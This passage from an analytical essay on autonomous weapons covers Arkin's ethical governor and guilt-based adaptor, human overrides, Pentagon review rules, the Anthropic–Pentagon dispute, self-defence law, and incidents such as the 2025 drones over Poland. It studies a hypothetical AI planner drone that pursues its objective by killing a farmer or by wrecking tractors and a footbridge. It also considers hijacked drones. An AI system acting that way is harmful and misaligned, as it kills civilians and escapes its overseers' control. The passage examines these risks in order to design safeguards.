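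| Machine choice | None for the machine, and Article 28 does not apply to it; people need a guilty mind of their own | The launch connects the state to the harm; it must still have broken an obligation | Probably a design claim, with the same obstacles |
| Deliberate human choice | Yes, if the person intended to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them; superiors may also be guilty | Yes, if the person acted for the state | No negligence claim if the attackers knew the target was civilian |

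## What each finding permits: further use of the weapon, and force in response

The patrol drone could fly again the morning after the farmer's death, long before any court rules on it. Whether it should fly depends partly on what gave it permission to fire. In most weapons, that permission is spread across orders, thresholds and settings. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor puts it in one component, so the governor is useful for studying permission, even though Arkin's team tested it only in simulation.

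### The ethical governor, step by step

The governor is named after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin set out the design in 2009, and *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes a later version. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It runs its checks only while the weapon is authorised to kill, a military need exists and a person has accepted responsibility.

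1. Certainty. The weapon's perception software assigns the target to a class, such as "combatant", with a level of certainty. If the level is below the threshold for that mission, the weapon holds fire and may move to get a better view.
2. Prohibitions. Programmers have written the law of war and the rules of engagement as logical conditions. If the attack would meet the conditions of any prohibition, the governor blocks it.
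3. Obligation. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. It is not enough that the attack is allowed.
4. Collateral damage. The governor searches the available weapons and firing positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target and does the least harm to anything else. The harm it will accept rises with the military importance of the target.
5. Release or suppression. If the attack passes every check, the command goes to the hardware. Otherwise the governor blocks it and reports the rule that stopped it.

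One simulation was loosely based on a 2006 decision by the US military not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated aircraft found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery and proposed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because it treated the cemetery as protected cultural property. In another simulation, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected a firing position that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It followed a table, set by its designers, of how much harm each level of military importance could justify.

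In both simulations the governor had correct information about its surroundings. Arkin and colleagues assume that a weapon can identify its targets accurately, but concede that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

The farmer's death shows how much depends on that assumption. In the classifier-error version, the farmer scores 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90, so the drone labels him an armed person. Under that label, the rule against attacking civilians does not apply, and the order to attack armed people near the road requires the drone to fire. Nobody is standing near him, so the estimate of collateral damage is zero. The governor releases the weapon, and would do the same in the broken-camera version, because every check relies on the same wrong label.

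The governor would probably stop the planner's drone from attacking the farmer. The drone has identified him as unarmed, and no rule of engagement requires it to shoot unarmed people, so the third check blocks the attack even without a rule forbidding it. That protection would disappear if the rules included the planner's objective as a duty to keep everyone off the road. The order to attack anyone digging is a similar duty, so in the lost-recall and commander versions the farmer would survive only if the governor held a prohibition that covered him and the drone could tell a farmer from a bomber.

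A governor protects better against a bad objective than against poor information about the situation. If an army responds to every wrongful killing by adding rules to the governor, it will do little to prevent killings caused by blurred lenses.

### Overriding the governor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a design in which people can overrule the governor in either direction. One operator can stop the weapon at once, but making it fire against the governor's advice takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system then reports the override to higher authorities and to lawyers. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system can err only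 by holding fire.

In the takeover version, the enemy stole a single key. If the drone had a governor that checked ordinary orders as well as the drone's own proposals, that key would not have been enough to make it attack a man it recognised as an unarmed farmer.

The override has a weakness, however. The design uses an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator overrides it to save someone. If the governor then receives better information and withdraws its permission, the same override, read literally, would mean "fire". The requirement for a second key should prevent this, but a separate stop command that always takes precedence would be safer.

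An override can also determine how an investigator classifies the death. If two officers read a warning that the target was a civilian, understood it and ordered the attack anyway, the killing was a deliberate human choice, and the system's log is the evidence.

### The ethical adaptor

The governor acts before a shot, while a second component, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards and can withdraw permission to use the weapon. The adaptor keeps a running number that its designers call guilt, though they don't suggest that the robot feels any. After each attack, the robot compares the harm it observes with the harm it predicted. The number rises if the difference exceeds a set tolerance, and criticism from operators can also raise it. It never falls during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

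Each type of weapon has its own guilt limit, which is lower for more destructive weapons. When guilt passes that limit, the adaptor disables that type of weapon. At maximum guilt, it disables all weapons, and the robot can only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed what happened or overridden the adaptor.

In the published test, a simulated helicopter dropped a guided bomb, having predicted no harm to civilians. Troops on the ground reported two dead civilians, and the helicopter detected serious damage to a nearby building. The adaptor multiplied each kind of harm by a weight, added the results and scaled the total by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance:

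Increase in guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each civilian death added 1 to the total. Civilian deaths beyond the number predicted, scored as one step, added 50, and damage to buildings beyond the prediction added 25. The total was high enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter used a missile for its next attack and killed more civilians than it had predicted. That brought the total to the maximum of 100, which disabled all its weapons.

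Arkin and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily and present the test as a proof of concept. The test therefore shows that the rule runs as written, but gives no evidence that 50 is a better weight than 5, or that the same deaths should add 77 points on an unimportant mission and only 38.5 on a vital one, as the formula implies. The team had also designed a review after each mission, which might add new prohibitions to the governor, but had not yet built it.

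The adaptor cannot distinguish bad luck from a fault. Suppose one drone in 100 has a fault that makes half its attacks do more harm than predicted, while one in 20 attacks by a sound drone does more harm than predicted. After one such attack, the chance that the drone is faulty is about 9%. If the next attack also does more harm than predicted, the chance rises to about 50%. The simulated helicopter lost all its weapons after two attacks, when a fault and bad luck would have been about equally likely on these invented figures. The adaptor also does not take into account how many attacks went as predicted, so two bad results in 100 attacks have the same effect as two in two.

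A 50% chance of a fault is still a good reason to stop firing before any review, because deaths can't be reversed. But it is a poor reason to scrap the drone or punish its crew.

A more serious limitation is that the adaptor responds mainly to harm the robot did not predict. Had the patrol drone carried one, its guilt might not have risen at all after the classifier error, because the drone would have recorded the dead farmer as a fighter unless someone on the ground reported the mistake. The planner predicted the farmer's death correctly, so the large penalties for excess harm would not apply and his death would add at most one point. At that rate, the planner could kill about 100 farmers before the adaptor disabled all its weapons. The adaptor is designed so that guilt results only from effects the robot did not intend, which makes it suitable for accidents but nearly useless when a machine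 achieves the outcome it was pursuing.

### Official permission

In the United States, a Department of Defense directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. At the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that the military can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

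Some weapons are exempt from the extra review, including those that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. A Patriot battery guarding an airfield in automatic mode would probably qualify, although Patriots killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption makes sense given how quickly these weapons must respond and what they target, but it also covers weapons with a record of fatal mistakes.

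Approval covers a weapon for particular uses. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's likely countermeasures, change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. After other changes, testers check that the weapon's critical safety features still work.

All these triggers are changes to the weapon or its circumstances, so a wrongful death is not one of them. The directive requires that people be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but it has no rule on when to suspend a weapon after a death or who may lift the suspension. If the farmer died from an error within the accepted rate, nothing about the drone has changed, and the directive would not clearly require anyone to review it again. The White House memorandum of June 2026 has a similar gap. It defines the response to an AI incident as dealing with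 degraded performance or with lost or leaked data, and the planner's performance was not degraded when it killed the farmer.

More recent policy favours speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 forbids the services to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a "material change creates new risk". It also allows interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and instructs commanders to weigh the risk of delay. Delay can kill people when enemy drones are overhead. But a death often reveals an existing risk that reviewers underestimated, and read literally, the memorandum would forbid a repeat review in that case because no material change created the risk.

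Another programme, Project Agincourt, ties the Pentagon's spending on autonomous systems to results. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its leaders wrote in October that the military would use performance in competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. This could remove bad weapons faster than any review. It could also reward a drone that destroys many targets but occasionally kills a civilian, unless evaluators count civilian deaths.

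### What each finding should trigger

The finding should determine how many weapons an army grounds and what conditions must be met before they fly again. Grounding a single drone is too little after a software error, but grounding the whole fleet over a cracked lens is probably too much.

| Finding | What should stop at once | What should happen before it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The faulty weapon, and others with the same part, software or history | Repair, then a retest of the whole sequence from sensor to shot |
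| Error within the accepted rate | Flights in the conditions that produce the error | A new decision on the rate, or tighter limits on time and place |
| Loss of control | Every weapon with the same key, link or rule for a silent link | New keys or a safer rule, and shorter missions until testers have confirmed that it works |
| Machine choice | Every weapon with the same objective | A new objective and a search for other harmful ways to satisfy it; otherwise withdrawal |
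| Deliberate human choice | The commander's authority to launch | Removal of the people responsible; the weapon itself may be sound |

Tighter limits can prevent many mistakes when the mistakes cluster. The army's 50 patrol drones make about seven mistakes a week. If low sun causes 80% of them, all in the two hours after dawn, grounding the drones for those two hours would reduce the number to about 1.4 a week. The road would be without drones for a twelfth of the day, and the army could post human guards then.

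Retesting works well for a lens and fairly well for a classifier, because testers can sample the conditions in which the weapon will operate and count its mistakes. A planner is harder to clear. Suppose engineers add a rule that it must never attack unarmed people. It might instead keep the farmers off the road by wrecking their tractors or the only footbridge. A random sample of test cases can easily miss such a plan, but the planner searches for the highest-scoring option and will find the plan if it scores best. It would be safer to replace the planner with one that can do less. If the army needs the full planner and nobody can say what tests would be enough, it should withdraw the weapon.

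Weapons that go on learning after launch raise the same difficulty. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out that certification may no longer hold once such a weapon meets conditions that its testers did not cover, and that an enemy can deliberately feed it misleading data. Arkin's team designed its own system to allow no learning during a mission and to tell the operator about every rule change before the next mission. This makes the weapon adapt more slowly, but it ensures that people have approved the version in use.

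Investigators will often not know the cause for weeks. The case for suspending use of the weapon in the meantime is strong for a patrol drone, which guards can replace. It is weaker for a battery that protects a barracks from missiles, since more people may die without it than from its errors. Commanders could keep such a battery in service but require approval for every shot when there is time.

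### A supplier withholds permission

A company can also decide that nobody has yet shown its product to be reliable enough for a weapon. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today. Anthropic refused to drop its contract's restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

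Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, but wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for illegal surveillance or for weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

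The Pentagon had set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After it, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case went on.

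The June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct at odds with its principles, one of which is that no company may be able to disable a military AI system. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the memorandum as covering AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower because it requires repeated conduct, not just a wish, but a supplier that wants to keep its contract may still avoid seeking such limits.

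The dispute was largely over two different questions, with Anthropic focused on whether the model was good enough for the job and the Pentagon on who should decide. The Pentagon has a point that officers answer to an elected government and a supplier does not, and that a weapon its maker can switch off in battle endangers the troops who rely on it. But refusing to sell a model for a use it cannot yet perform reliably is different from switching it off later, and the right to decide does not make the model more reliable. The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic tests that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected. Publishing such tests for this kind of model would have been a better response to Amodei than a blacklist.

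The argument was also partly about what "autonomous weapons" means, and Tan sees the lack of an agreed definition as a critical gap. Amodei's statement was about weapons that take people out of the loop entirely, while the directive also includes weapons that an operator can step in and stop. A contract that banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining the term might or might not have covered the patrol drone with its ten-second delay.

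### Destroying a weapon that threatens life

If the weapon is still dangerous, other people need not wait for an investigation before using force against it. Suppose the patrol drone is circling over the field, ready to fire again, and the farmer's neighbour has a rifle. Presumably the neighbour may shoot it down whether or not it chose to kill.

The explanation for a threat matters more when the threat is a person. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined someone thrown down a well who will crush you at the bottom unless you destroy the falling body with a ray gun. The falling person has done nothing wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether you may save yourself. This problem does not arise with a drone, whether it has malfunctioned, escaped control or followed its objective, because it has no life to lose and no claim against anyone who breaks it. The danger to other people still limits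 what the neighbour may do, since a damaged drone might fall on a house or its missile might go off.

Governments have faced similar choices with runaway aircraft. On 4 July 1989 the pilot of a Soviet MiG-23 fighter ejected over Poland after engine trouble, but the aircraft flew on for about 900 kilometres. American F-15s followed it across the Netherlands. Shooting it down over populated areas could have killed people on the ground, and it ran out of fuel before reaching the sea. It crashed into a house in Belgium and killed a teenager. Belgium complained that Moscow had been slow to give warning, but did not treat the crash as an attack.

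A state may generally act against an unmanned weapon in its own airspace. Over the high seas or in another country, it needs a further justification. One possibility is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker aground off Cornwall, to burn the oil before it reached the coast. The International Law Commission later cited the bombing as an example of necessity. Destroying a stray drone that threatened a ship would be comparable, as long as the force was limited to the drone. To justify bombing the base that launched it, a state would have to rely on self-defence.

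### When a state is hit by mistake

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". It leaves open whether a state can carry out an armed attack by accident. The International Court of Justice has twice addressed closely related questions without settling this one.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court distinguished an armed attack from a mere frontier incident by its scale and effects, a test that does not mention intention. But when it considered raids from Nicaragua into Honduras and Costa Rica, it said it knew too little about their circumstances or "possible motivations" to decide easily whether they were armed attacks. This implies that motive is relevant to the classification.

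The *Oil Platforms* judgment (2003) went further. The United States had destroyed Iranian platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and claimed self-defence against missile and mine attacks on shipping. One missile had hit the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker. The court reasoned that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at that particular ship, and had been programmed only to hit something in Kuwaiti waters. It also found that the United States had not shown that Iran laid a certain mine with the specific intention of harming American ships. The court rejected the claim of self-defence, although it accepted that the mining of a single warship might be enough to justify self-defence.

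Autonomous weapons are built to be launched at an area and to find a target there, much as the court described the missile. If an armed attack has to be aimed at a particular state's ship or soldier, as this reasoning implies, a government could send such weapons into busy waters and claim that it had attacked nobody. William Taft, then the US State Department's legal adviser, objected in 2004 that a requirement of specific intent would encourage indiscriminate attacks. Taft was defending his own government's conduct, but the objection is sound. A narrower reading of the judgment avoids the problem. On that reading, the court was asking whether Iran had attacked the United States or somebody else, and a state can intend to attack without caring whom it hits.

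The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), in which legal experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations, considers spying software that unexpectedly does serious damage in another country. Most of the experts thought that whether this was an armed attack depended only on its scale and effects, not on intention. Others disagreed but accepted that the victim could act to stop the damage. The majority added that any forceful response would still have to be necessary, and that this requirement would be a significant hurdle.

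The majority's view seems the better one for weapons, because the victim can see the damage long before it can learn the cause. It also takes the cause into account where it is relevant, in deciding what force is necessary. Suppose the patrol drone had crossed a border and killed several people. If a broken part sent it there and it has crashed, there is nothing left to stop, and bombing its base would be punishment. If it is still flying and its owners cannot recall it, the neighbouring state may destroy the drone but would gain nothing by attacking the people who have lost control of it. If the cause is an objective that the army refuses to change, more drones will come. After a warning, force against the launch site might be necessary, even though nobody in that army wants to kill the neighbours.

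The difficult case is a state that must act before it knows the facts. The Tallinn experts would ask whether the state reasonably believed it was under attack. The court in *Oil Platforms* was stricter, holding that necessity is an objective requirement that leaves no room for a state's discretion. Under that test, a state that struck back after reasonably mistaking a malfunction for the start of a war would have broken the law.

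In practice, governments have often waited rather than respond with force. On 9 March 2022 an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Two days later India said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, but did not fire back. India did not agree to the investigation, and in August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. India's first explanation was at best incomplete, but it had given Pakistan a reason for restraint while it was deciding how to respond.

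### The drones over Poland

A more ambiguous case came on the night of 9 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament the next day that drones had violated Poland's airspace 19 times. Polish and allied aircraft shot down three or four of them. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that usually carry no explosives. They appear to have flown programmed routes rather than picked targets, so they probably were not autonomous weapons, but autonomous weapons will cause the same argument that these drones did.

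Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland and offered to talk. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said it had warned the Poles and that jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake. Tusk replied that Poland knew it was not.

Poland's best evidence that the drones were sent deliberately was how many crossed the border: 19. Ukraine counted about 415 drones that night. If each had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of straying into Poland, about four would have done so, and 19 would be almost impossible. But this calculation assumes that drones go astray independently, and a jammer or a wrong map can misdirect dozens at once. The number therefore rules out 19 separate faults but not one shared cause. Only the drones' stored routes would show whether anyone had programmed them to cross the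 border, and even a programmed crossing might have been meant to test Poland's defences rather than to do damage.

Poland could act without first settling whether the drones were lost or sent deliberately. Its pilots could shoot at unidentified drones over Polish territory in either case. Poland then asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which applies when a member feels threatened. It did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence against an armed attack. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional. This was a sensible description because Poland's allies could agree on it without agreeing about intent.

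A house in the village of Wyryki lost its roof while Poland was defending against the drones, and officials at first linked the damage to them. A week later, the newspaper Rzeczpospolita reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had hit the house after its guidance failed. Tusk said that all responsibility lay with those behind the drone provocation. Russia may well bear most of the blame, but someone still had to find out why the missile failed, because Polish pilots would rely on others like it next time.

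### Agreements about incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar dangers by treaty. In 1971 each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A 1972 agreement set rules for encounters between their warships and aircraft at sea. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Ships' captains can learn such rules, but an autonomous vessel would need them in its software before it sailed.

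In September 2026 the United States proposed an AI "notification mechanism" with China for warning each other of incidents that might threaten national security, according to dpa-AFX's *AI On Track To 'crowd Out' Human Decision-making In Warfare*. Early warning would help most with a weapon that is still flying, because the launching state could pass on the weapon's route, its remaining fuel and the best way to bring it down. Belgium did not learn all of this about the MiG in time.

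A third party may have caused the incident. Senator Gallego's office (2026) published questions to Hegseth, including whether the Pentagon had assessed efforts by adversaries to cause or exploit autonomous weapons incidents in order to undermine American rights to bases and overflight. An adversary could do this by hacking an American drone and using it to kill civilians near a base in an allied country, and the ally would want proof that the drone had been hacked.

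The main problem with a hotline is that a government that attacked on purpose would also call to report a malfunction. A government's report is more believable if it also does something that an attacker would be reluctant to do, such as grounding every weapon of that type, handing over the flight records or letting the victim's engineers watch the retest. Russia offered Poland talks. India went somewhat further by dismissing officers, but did not share its investigation. A useful agreement would list such steps in advance and set deadlines in hours for the warning and in days for the records, because a government under pressure to retaliate cannot wait five months for an inquiry's result.
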